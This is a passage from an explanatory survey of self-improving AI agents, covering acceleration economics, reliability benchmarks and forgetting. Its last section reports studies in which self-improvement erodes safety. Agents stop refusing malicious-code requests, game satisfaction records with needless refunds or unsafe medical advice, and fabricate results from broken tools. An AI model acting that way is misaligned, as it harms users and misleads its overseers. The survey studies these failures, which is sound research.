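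A longer experiment gives less support for compounding. Zhang and colleagues let the whole hyperagent change for 200 iterations. Runs starting from transferred hyperagents reached 64.0% and runs starting from the initial agent reached 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred agents' early advantage had almost disappeared, although a ceiling on the scores could be hiding a remaining difference. A human-designed grader scored 67.0%. Zhang and colleagues see signs that improvements can accumulate across runs, but say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

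### Dream-RSI

Testing an improver takes a lot of effort because its quality shows only after many attempts. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by researchers at Google, reduces that effort by testing new search strategies on records of old searches.

In a typical search, an agent tries to write a faster program for a graphics processor. An evaluator scores each attempt, and later attempts can continue from earlier ones, so the attempts form a tree. A separate program, the exploration policy, decides which attempts to continue, how many to run in parallel and when to stop. Another agent rewrites this policy between searches. The models, the evaluator and the procedure for rewriting the policy stay the same.

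When a new policy chooses to continue an old attempt, the software looks up the recorded result instead of running the search agent again. Suppose a search made 100 attempts and found its best program on attempt 80. Replay might show that a policy that abandoned weak branches sooner would have reached that program after 40. The system scores each policy on all past searches, with higher scores for good results, few calls to the search agent and parallel work, and uses the best policy in the next search.

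Replay can return only recorded results, so the quality part of the score can't exceed the best result in the record. Replay rewards a policy for reaching known results sooner, but not for finding something that all earlier searches missed. Only the next live search can show whether the policy can do that.

Zheng and colleagues compared Dream-RSI with the same system using an unchanged policy. On two GPU tasks, the unchanged version needed 2.43 and 1.79 times as many attempts as Dream-RSI to reach similar results. On two others, Dream-RSI found programs that ran 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast, with similar budgets. Of three mathematics problems, Dream-RSI did slightly better on one, tied on another and did slightly worse on the third.

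The headline figure of up to 162 times fewer agent calls overstates what replay contributes. In a search for faster software for Lasso, a statistical method, Dream-RSI used 317 calls with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while an earlier system, SimpleTES, used 51,200 with a different model. But the unchanged policy with Gemini 3.1 Pro needed only 550 calls, 93 times fewer than SimpleTES, so changing the policy cut calls by a factor of only 1.7. Dream-RSI's software was faster on average than the unchanged policy's, but slower on five of the six test datasets. The result with Gemini 3.7 Flash was more convincing, because Dream-RSI's software was faster on five of the six datasets and took 1,879 calls to find instead of 3,200.

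Dream-RSI also raised an agent harness's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 72.5% to 80.9%, compared with 79% for Meta-Harness. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final score. Zheng and colleagues did not include a run with an unchanged policy because they estimated that it would cost over $100,000.

These experiments suggest that updating the policy often helps, but they don't include a swap test between earlier and later policies. On one GPU task, performance was 1.90 when the system replayed all past searches and 1.59 when it replayed only the latest. This may mean that experience accumulates, but the better result also took 786 calls instead of 430.

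### How much AI research AI does

AI companies run a larger improvement loop, in which current models help people build the next ones. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

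Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, which will make it easier to see whether the rise continues.

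Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose Claude finished its 26% instantly, the other 74% took as long as before, and the tasks had to be done one after another. Research would then go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. It could be smaller if people spend much of the saved time checking Claude's work, or if Claude mostly does work no one would otherwise have bothered to do.

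Other company figures have similar limits. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code and that code output per person is eight times its earlier level, but research progress may not have grown as much. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure what they achieve with them.

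METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a research task with a measurable result in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. At METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%. Newer models may do better, and the program was hard to improve because it was already highly optimized.

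One possible explanation is that agents mostly find the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that help pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches is very useful at first, but its contribution falls once those branches are bare. A taller robot can then reach more fruit. In the same way, each new model could bring another burst of progress without the gains compounding.

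### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models the conditions under which AI would keep accelerating its own progress. The paper calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and computing power. Recent progress can't directly show whether AI meets this definition, because companies have been adding both.

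Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms affect how easy it is to find further improvements. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find improvements. The combined strength of the loops is

E = s + r × c

Here, c is the percentage rise in AI capabilities from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, r is the percentage rise in the rate of algorithmic progress from a 1% gain in capabilities, and s is the direct effect of a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency on that rate. The growth rate rises if E is above 1, stays constant if E is exactly 1 (exponential growth), and falls if E is below 1.

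For example, if s is 0.5, r is 1 and c is 0.4, then E is 0.9 and the growth rate falls. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and r rises to 1.5, E becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates. So a modest change in one link can push E past the threshold. Progress continues even below the threshold. With a constant E of 0.5, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow with the square of time and would have no ceiling like the 50 points in the earlier series.

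The model also shows that fully automating AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers' progress could still slow down over time if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. In traditional industries, s alone is well below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reported productivity gains among AI engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, productivity would grow about 2.4-fold at 9% per point and about 4-fold at 15%. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be getting stronger.

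That last point is central to the best case for acceleration. The 9% describes the whole period since coding agents arrived, so the current figure may be higher. To meet the 15% threshold, AI only needs to make researchers productive enough, not do research without them. AI labor can also grow much faster than human labor. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow to tens and then hundreds of thousands, most of them agents that work around the clock. Anthropic was already running about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform in August. A better model can upgrade all of them at once, and its revenue can pay for more computing power.

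The main argument against this case is that other inputs may run short. Running more agents takes more computing power, and so does testing their ideas. If the supply of chips grows slowly, thousands of extra agents may spend most of their time waiting for results. If agents write code well but choose research questions badly, the hardest decisions would still fall to a limited number of people. Algorithmic progress has also depended on growth in computing power, and shortages of electricity or capital could slow that growth. Even if AI speeds up its own research, it might improve mainly at that research and much less at other economically valuable work.

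The gap between 9% and 15% is too uncertain to settle the dispute. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call its calibration very loose. They don't find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

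## Testing reliability when the tasks change

An improved agent may still fail when a user rewords a request, a tool changes or a new kind of task arrives. It may also fail at a task it solved before, because a model's output varies from run to run. Reliability tests therefore begin with an agent that has stopped learning and run it several times on the same tasks.

### Repeated runs of the same task

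Most benchmarks report an average success rate, which can be the same for two very different agents. Suppose agent A solves the same 90% of its tasks every time and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A company could give agent A the tasks it can do and leave the rest to people, but agent B might fail at any task.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k that separates the two. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If the agent solves task t with probability pₜ, then

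pass^k = average over tasks of (pₜ)ᵏ

For eight runs, agent A has a pass^8 of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 90%. Agent B has 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Researchers don't know pₜ, so they run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 28/45, or 62%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 64%, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average.

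τ-bench tests agents on customer service tasks. A language model plays the customer, the agent changes orders or flight bookings, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the average chance of solving the same task in all eight runs, was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. These tasks take only minutes, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) extends the measure to longer ones.

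Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from ability. If p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

This is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so it is useful only alongside the success rate. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.64.

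Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on every task from τ-bench and GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. All had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Over 24 months of releases, a combined reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later ones may do better. The researchers also used only one harness per benchmark, and another might give different results.

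An acceptance test that compares average scores can't distinguish agent A from agent B. A self-improvement loop that uses such a test could therefore make a dependable agent erratic without lowering its average score.

### Reworded requests, changed tools and injected faults

In a perturbation test, a tester changes one thing about a task and checks whether the agent still succeeds. For the agent that answers questions about a sales database, the tester could ask for "March shipments" instead of "orders that went out in March", change the format of the dates, or make one in five queries time out.

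To score robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate with a change by its success rate without it, and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, injected faults such as failed logins and tool errors with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats the tools used. Most models coped well with the faults and the format changes, but many did noticeably worse when the request was reworded. They caution that these changes cover only some of those an agent would meet in practice.

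Testing at a single level of disruption can miss the point at which an agent starts to fail, so *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses graded levels. Rewording ranges from replacing words with synonyms to paraphrasing whole requests, and tool failures range from 5–10% of calls to 25–30%.

The changes in *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) can also make the agent's information wrong. *AgentPerturb* alters the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the description of the tools. It alters each by removing something needed, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error, which gives 12 kinds of change. An independent model checks that the goal is the same and the task is still solvable. When a change removes necessary information, the agent can get it back by asking.

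Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and legal work, and Toolathlon covers long tasks in ordinary software.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, changed | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
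| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Average of all ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

On average, the models lost 21.8% of their original score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best original score on APEX-Agents and lost nearly half of it, a fall of 41 points. With only 25 tasks, small differences between models mean little, but that fall is far too large to be noise. More capable models tended to lose less, though with ten models the trend wasn't statistically significant.

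The most damaging changes differed between the benchmarks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did by far the most harm. On APEX-Agents, the damage was spread over several kinds of change, and errors in the written procedures did slightly more harm than the others. Among changes to tools, rewriting a tool's description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool.

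A false description may do more harm than a broken tool because the misdescribed tool still runs and returns no error, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. This would also explain why the models in the study by Rabanser and colleagues handled faults so well. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed the changed version of a task it had originally solved. They found that the agent rarely questioned the altered information.

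Success rates also don't show how many extra tokens an agent uses to recover from a change. With Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, successful attempts used 73% more tokens on average after a change, although the median barely moved. The average rose because a few attempts used far more tokens, for instance when the agent kept guessing how to call a tool.

### Four streams of changing tasks

A self-improving agent can add wrong or irrelevant information to its own input, such as a learned rule that no longer holds or doesn't apply to the current task. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for three methods using the same frozen model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. ReasoningBank retrieves the most similar past lesson, GEPA rewrites part of the system prompt, and Meta-Harness edits the prompt, memory, skills and control code.

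Each agent worked through a stream of training tasks in blocks of 50. After each task, it was told only whether it had succeeded. It was never told when a new block began.

| Stream | Order of the blocks | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | questions about a Formula 1 database, a programming forum's database, a medical database | the data and its conventions |
| Workflow | tool requests with missing details, then complete requests | whether the agent should ask first |
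| Domain | simulated science experiments, complete tool requests, the Formula 1 database | the whole environment |
| Compound | the forum database, the Formula 1 database, incomplete requests, complete requests | topic, then domain, then workflow |

After every block, Chen and colleagues froze the harness and ran it eight times on each of 50 held-out tasks from every group in the stream (90 for the science experiments). Let A[t, k] be the accuracy on group k after t training tasks, and Bₖ the accuracy before any training. If the block for group k ends at task τₖ and the whole stream ends at task T, then

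plasticity: Pₖ = A[τₖ, k] − Bₖ

interference: Iₖ = average of max(0, Bₖ − A[t, k]) over the checkpoints before group k's block

forgetting: Fₖ = max(0, A[τₖ, k] − A[T, k])

Plasticity is how much the agent's performance on a group improves while it trains on that group. Interference (I) is how much performance on a group drops before the agent trains on it, and forgetting (F) is how much it drops after the agent moves on. Stability is −(I + F), averaged over the groups, so a perfectly stable agent scores zero. Because I and F include losses but not gains, random variation alone makes stability slightly negative.

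The workflow stream uses two sets of tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. In BFCL-Miss, the user leaves out details that the agent must ask for. In BFCL-Base, the user supplies everything, and an unnecessary question counts against the agent. With GEPA, results on BFCL-Miss were:

| Point in the stream | Accuracy on BFCL-Miss | Runs in which the agent asks for the missing detail |
|---|---|---|
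| Before training | 53.8% | roughly 4–6% |
| After the BFCL-Miss block | 69.3% | 29.8% |
| After the BFCL-Base block | 56.3% | 11.2% |

For BFCL-Miss, plasticity is 69.3 − 53.8, or 15.5 points, and forgetting is 69.3 − 56.3, or 13 points. There is no interference because the BFCL-Miss block comes first. Accuracy on BFCL-Base rose from 77.3% to 83.8%, so the average over both groups ended 4.5 points above where it started. A developer who checked only that average would not notice that the agent had lost 13 of the 15.5 points it gained on BFCL-Miss in the first block.

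The two workflows don't conflict, because a rule to ask when a detail is missing and otherwise act would suit both. But the second block contained no incomplete requests, so nothing in its feedback showed that the agent still needed to ask about missing details.

### Why the gains faded

Over the four streams, all three methods ended ahead of the starting harness on average.

| Method | Final gain | Plasticity | Stability |
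|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 2.5 points | 3.3 | −1.9 |
| GEPA | 3.7 points | 6.2 | −4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 1.4 points | 2.2 | −2.1 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods trade stability for plasticity. GEPA fits that description, since it learned the most and lost the most. Meta-Harness fits it less well, because on average it was slightly worse than ReasoningBank on both measures. Differences of a point or two also mean little, because the untrained harness scored between 77.1% and 79.2% on BFCL-Base in different streams even though the agent had not changed.

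Chen and colleagues trace GEPA's losses to its use of a single prompt for every task. In the compound stream, after two blocks of database questions, the prompt was full of instructions to explore the data and test each query. On BFCL-Miss, the agent then looked things up when it should have asked the user, and its accuracy was 6.8 points below the untrained harness's. The same problem lowered accuracy by 4.8 points with Meta-Harness.

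GEPA also lost some earlier lessons as it learned from later blocks. In the topic stream, the rules for the Formula 1 database fell from 100% of GEPA's learned text to 75.2% and then 40.2%, while the gain on that database went from 7.5 points to 3.5 and then to a loss of 2. In the compound stream, GEPA condensed seven sections about databases into one, from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and the four-point gain on Formula 1 questions disappeared. But the agent didn't always forget lessons when their share of the text shrank. In the same stream, it kept 6 of the 7 points it had gained on the forum database, even though the share of text about that database fell from 100% to 14.7%.

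GEPA sometimes avoided the problem without being told to. In the domain stream, where the blocks had almost nothing in common, it added new sections, kept the old ones word for word, and forgot nothing. But in the compound stream, it condensed the database sections even though the next block was just as different.

Meta-Harness keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on separate tasks of the current kind. This check rejected at least half of the edits in the topic and workflow streams. Without it, stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 in the topic stream and from −0.5 to −5.5 in the workflow stream. However, the check can't detect harm to earlier kinds of task. In the compound stream, it accepted an edit that replaced the rule about missing details with an instruction to act immediately. The agent then asked a question in 8.5% of BFCL-Miss runs, down from 60.8%, and accuracy fell by about 10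 points.

ReasoningBank doesn't overwrite lessons, but it can retrieve the wrong one. Requests in BFCL-Miss and BFCL-Base are worded so similarly that their embeddings are as close across the two sets as within each one. By the end of the workflow stream, 52% of BFCL-Miss runs received a lesson from BFCL-Base, and the gain on BFCL-Miss had dropped from 12.5 points to 4.5. Before a group's own block began, the agent had only other groups' lessons to retrieve, and it always retrieved one, however poor the match. Requiring a minimum similarity would prevent some of these poor matches, but it couldn't separate BFCL-Miss from BFCL-Base because their requests are too similar.

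Mixing different kinds of task doesn't solve the problem either. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the four groups of tasks in the compound stream, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9. Xu had more success with mixed tasks when agents rewrote their own harnesses, possibly because each edit drew on 60 tasks from five benchmarks and could add hundreds of lines of code. Even then, the average didn't show how much results varied by benchmark. In three separate searches with GPT-5.6 Sol, scores on two of the five benchmarks rose every time, but scores on the other three rose in some searches and fell in others.

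### EvoPathBench

Chen and colleagues measured average accuracy, which can hide large losses in a few runs. EvoPathBench, the benchmark of trading tasks that Lin and colleagues published in September 2026, also examines how losses are distributed. It contains 1,800 streams of five learning episodes each. Some episodes use real price records from the Binance exchange, and others use artificial data with similar patterns. In half the streams, the agent's trades don't affect prices. In the other half, it trades with five simulated opponents, and orders do affect prices.

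The model and tools stay fixed while the agent updates its memory or skills. Lin and colleagues freeze these before the first episode and after each of the five, which gives six checkpoints, K₀ to K₅. They test read-only copies on held-out episodes. Each stream follows one of three plans:

- Accumulation: five episodes of one kind, followed by tests on similar episodes and on episodes with different opponents or a different presentation of the data.
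- Interference: two episodes of one kind and then three of other kinds. The test compares performance on the first kind at K₂ and K₅.
- Reversal: three episodes in which a certain relation holds and then two in which it has changed. The test is whether the agent adjusts to the change.

The main score is the agent's result minus the result of an identical agent that goes through the same stream without learning. The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway. Lin and colleagues also switch off the agent's memory or skills during some tests to see whether a gain comes from them.

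| Skill method | Gain on similar episodes | Gain after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.597 | 0.537 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.822 | 0.293 |
| SkillOpt | 0.763 | −0.273 |
| SkillGrad | 0.555 | −0.383 |
| SkillX | 0.252 | −0.091 |

All five skill methods helped the agent on similar episodes. After the shift, all five did worse, and three left the agent worse off than if it had learned nothing. The scores are in the benchmark's own units, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their values. SkillBoost clearly performed best, but the same seven researchers built both it and the benchmark, so an independent test is desirable.

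Replacing the underlying model is another kind of shift. Lin and colleagues gave three smaller models skills that Qwen3.8-Max had developed. SkillBoost's skills raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 1.96 but Qwen3.5-9B's by only 0.03.

### Losses in a minority of paths

In the interference streams, most paths showed no loss between K₂ and K₅. Performance fell in 20.8% of cases with SkillOpt, compared with 23.6% for the agent that never learned. But the average drop in those cases was larger with SkillOpt, at 5.6 compared with 3.1. The worst tenth of SkillOpt's results had an average loss of 12.7 and accounted for about 87% of its total loss. SkillBoost had the best average change of any method, but its performance still fell in 21.3% of cases.

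An agent that never learns cannot forget, so its losses must come from chance. Its losses are also concentrated in a few cases. SkillOpt was the only method with a larger average loss than this agent. The results therefore show serious forgetting for one method, but not for self-improving agents in general. Lin and colleagues add that several methods with small losses had learned little useful.

The reversal streams did not show which method was best, because no method's improvement after the change was statistically significant once Lin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. A memory that writes a rule after a single episode had the best average after two contrary episodes, but it made the agent worse on ordinary new episodes, perhaps because many of its rules were flukes. A memory that uses a rule only after several episodes support it adjusted less. That is not necessarily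 a mistake, because two contrary episodes after three supporting ones may not be enough evidence to abandon a rule in a noisy market.

### Good candidates that the agent did not keep

Lin and colleagues also tested the skill updates that an agent had proposed and rejected. When a skill updater proposed four candidates each time instead of one, the best candidate improved by 0.496 on unseen episodes. But the gap between the best candidate and the one the updater kept grew by 0.163, and performance after a shift fell by 1.463. The extra proposals helped little because the updater couldn't tell which ones would work on new episodes, as one would expect from the earlier calculations about choosing among noisy scores.

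They then compared two rules for accepting updates. The safeguarded rule required an update to show an improvement without harming results on earlier cases. The open rule did not require this.

| Measure | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Validation agreed with results on unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better updates missed | 0% | 16.5% |
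| Share of the available gain captured | 69.0% | 47.2% |

The safeguards halved the number of harmful updates accepted, mostly by accepting fewer updates overall, and they missed many good ones. They did not make validation any better at predicting results on unseen episodes. They were still worthwhile in these tests, since performance after a shift was 1.420 higher with them. With better evaluation of candidate updates, an agent could keep more of the good ones without accepting more of the bad ones.

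All this evidence comes from trading. Each episode has 24 market steps and three decisions, and luck strongly affects the outcome, which makes it hard to learn a correct rule from five episodes. A coding agent usually gets clearer feedback, so it might learn more reliably and choose better updates. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that gains can also be lost outside trading, but they don't show that the losses there would be similar in size or pattern.

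### Whether experience makes the work cheaper

Experience can also help an agent do the same work with less effort. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracks both success and token use over sequences of five tasks. In some sequences, the agent does one task three times and then two variants of it, such as the same search on a different website. In others, it does three unrelated tasks between its first and last attempts at a task. The benchmark has 32 basic tasks, which involve either websites or the computer's own files and programs.

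The table shows average token use on the easy tasks of the first type. Codex used GPT-5.5, and the other agents used Claude Opus 4.6.

| Agent | First attempt | Third attempt | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 140,000 |
| Claude Code | 252,000 | 100,000 | 172,000 | 105,000 |
| Codex | 129,000 | 115,000 | 107,000 | 158,000 |
| OpenClaw | 1,905,000 | 1,119,000 | 869,000 | 898,000 |

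GenericAgent's use fell by 68% over three attempts at the original task. It kept about three quarters of that reduction on the first variant and less than half on the second, so part of what it had learned was specific to the original task.

Jiang and colleagues use the term "pseudo-evolution" for an agent that seems to learn but whose token use doesn't fall with experience, and they give OpenClaw as the main example. In this test, however, OpenClaw's average token use also fell, by 41% between the first and third attempts. Codex's fell little, but it had used the fewest tokens to begin with and so had less to cut. Steady token use can therefore mean either that an agent isn't learning or that it was already efficient.

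Other benchmarks follow agents over time but differ in what they measure. According to the comparison by Lin and colleagues, SEA-Gym and PAST-Bench both test transfer fully, but SEA-Gym tests retention fully and rule changes only in part, while PAST-Bench does the reverse.

### Rare cases, attackers and months of use

Tests of this size will usually miss rare, serious failures. If one request in 1,000 could lead the agent to delete a customer's records, a random set of 50 held-out tasks has a 95% chance of containing no such request. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their combined score so that a good average can't hide them. They found fewer violations in recent models, but two benchmarks aren't enough to establish how often the worst violations would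 occur.

These tests also omit attackers. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks, and the changes in AgentPerturb leave the user's goal achievable. An attacker would look for the most damaging change and could keep trying until one worked, so an agent's average loss under ordinary changes is a poor guide to how it would perform under attack. Separate benchmarks such as AgentDojo test attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads.

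The streams are also short compared with real use. The longest in the study by Chen and colleagues has 200 training tasks, which an agent handling 100 requests a day would finish in two days. EvoPathBench allows five updates and SEA-Eval covers five tasks. None of these tests can show what happens to a memory or prompt after thousands of changes, or after a company has replaced its software several times. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, because an agent that passed in January may be working with different tools and data by June.

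## How safety behavior is lost during self-improvement

An agent can get better at its tasks while becoming more willing to write malware, give away money or pass on private data. This can happen without an attacker because most update rules reward only completed tasks. If no practice task calls for a refusal, a version that refuses harmful requests gets the same score as one that carries them out, so the acceptance test can't distinguish them. If a practice task does call for caution, a refusal may count as a failure.

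Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, define misevolution as self-improvement that departs from what its designers intended and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They tested four pathways: changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, give a simple definition of the loss. Let J(A) be the expected share of agent A's responses that respect the safety rule for the task. An agent has become less safe after K updates if

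J(A_K) < J(A₀)

This comparison doesn't show why safety fell. The agent may have learned something harmful, its prompt may have become longer, or the agent may now succeed at harmful tasks that it used to attempt and fail.

### Training on harmless tasks

Absolute Zero trains a model on coding puzzles it writes itself. Shao and colleagues gave four models harmful requests before and after this training. The requests came from HarmBench (which has 400), SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) and RedCode-Gen (160, all for malicious code).

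| Model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Every score fell. The smallest drop on HarmBench was only 18 answers and could be partly chance, but SALAD-Bench is large enough to rule out chance. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before training and only one afterwards. Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves for 200 steps, tested the models every ten, and found that safety declined gradually.

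Some of this decline may reflect greater skill. At least two of the four were base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, so some of their "safe" answers may have been failed attempts at harmful ones. That explanation fits AgentGen less well, because it started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. AgentGen trains an agent on planning tasks in environments that a model invents, and this agent also became less safe on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 tests.

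SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practicing on increasingly difficult tasks, carried out unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before training and 55.3% afterwards. The original agent refused some harmful requests that the trained agent carried out. In one case, the trained agent began inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. On phishing websites, unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, but the figures for any one kind of risk are very uncertain because the 140 test cases were spread over ten kinds.

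Shao and colleagues inspected the puzzles and solutions from one model's Absolute Zero training and found no unsafe content. They then fine-tuned the original 7B coding model on the correctly solved puzzles instead of using reinforcement learning. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas with reinforcement learning it fell to 63.5%. They suggest that optimization pressure may be a primary cause of the decline. The result also looks like ordinary forgetting, which is often worse with fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning.

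### Lessons that encourage action

An agent's refusals can disappear without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent (a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent), running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, collect strategies over three rounds on 50 software issues. The share of issues it solved rose from 46% to 60%. They then put the strategies and memories into its prompt and gave it the RedCode-Gen requests.

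The agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, or from 159 of the 160 requests to 87. The share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, it neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack, so the increase in usable malware was smaller than the fall in refusals.

The prompt before learning only described the agent as a helpful coding assistant. The later prompt was much longer and stated three times that the agent could learn from "previous successful software engineering tasks". The comparison can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the wording or the extra length.

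A second experiment looked at shortcuts that had earned approval in the past. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six past interactions and the success rate of every available action, and these records favored a bad action. In one customer service case, refunds had the highest success rate, and a customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?" An affected agent issued a refund instead of explaining the policy.

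The table shows how many of the ten cases in each area a model judge marked as unsafe in one run, for three of the seven models.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The unsafe rate averaged 71.8% across all seven models, compared with zero when the agent had no memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed its records and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot, but Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services, explaining that the danger outweighed the low satisfaction scores for that advice. Shao and colleagues think that obvious danger or illegality triggers a model's safety training, while a needless refund doesn't.

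These cases show that models will follow misleading records, but not how often agents would build up such records on their own. The researchers wrote the memories, and the service agent's instructions defined success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90. The judging seems sound, since human experts disagreed with the model judge on at most two of the 40 cases for any model.

In a more realistic version, a customer service agent built its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its behavior was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then associated refunds with good ratings. The result comes from only one run with ten test questions. The simulated customer's rating instructions are also hard to interpret, because the version printed in the paper rewards a salesperson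 for lying about a drone and doesn't mention refunds.

Memory may also make an agent more likely to invent results. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a broken tool. GPT-4.1 made up a result in 60% of the tasks without memory and in 70% with a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans. Qwen3-Coder-480B's rate rose from 63.3% to 73.3%. Each increase is a difference of only three tasks.

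### Learned content and prompt length

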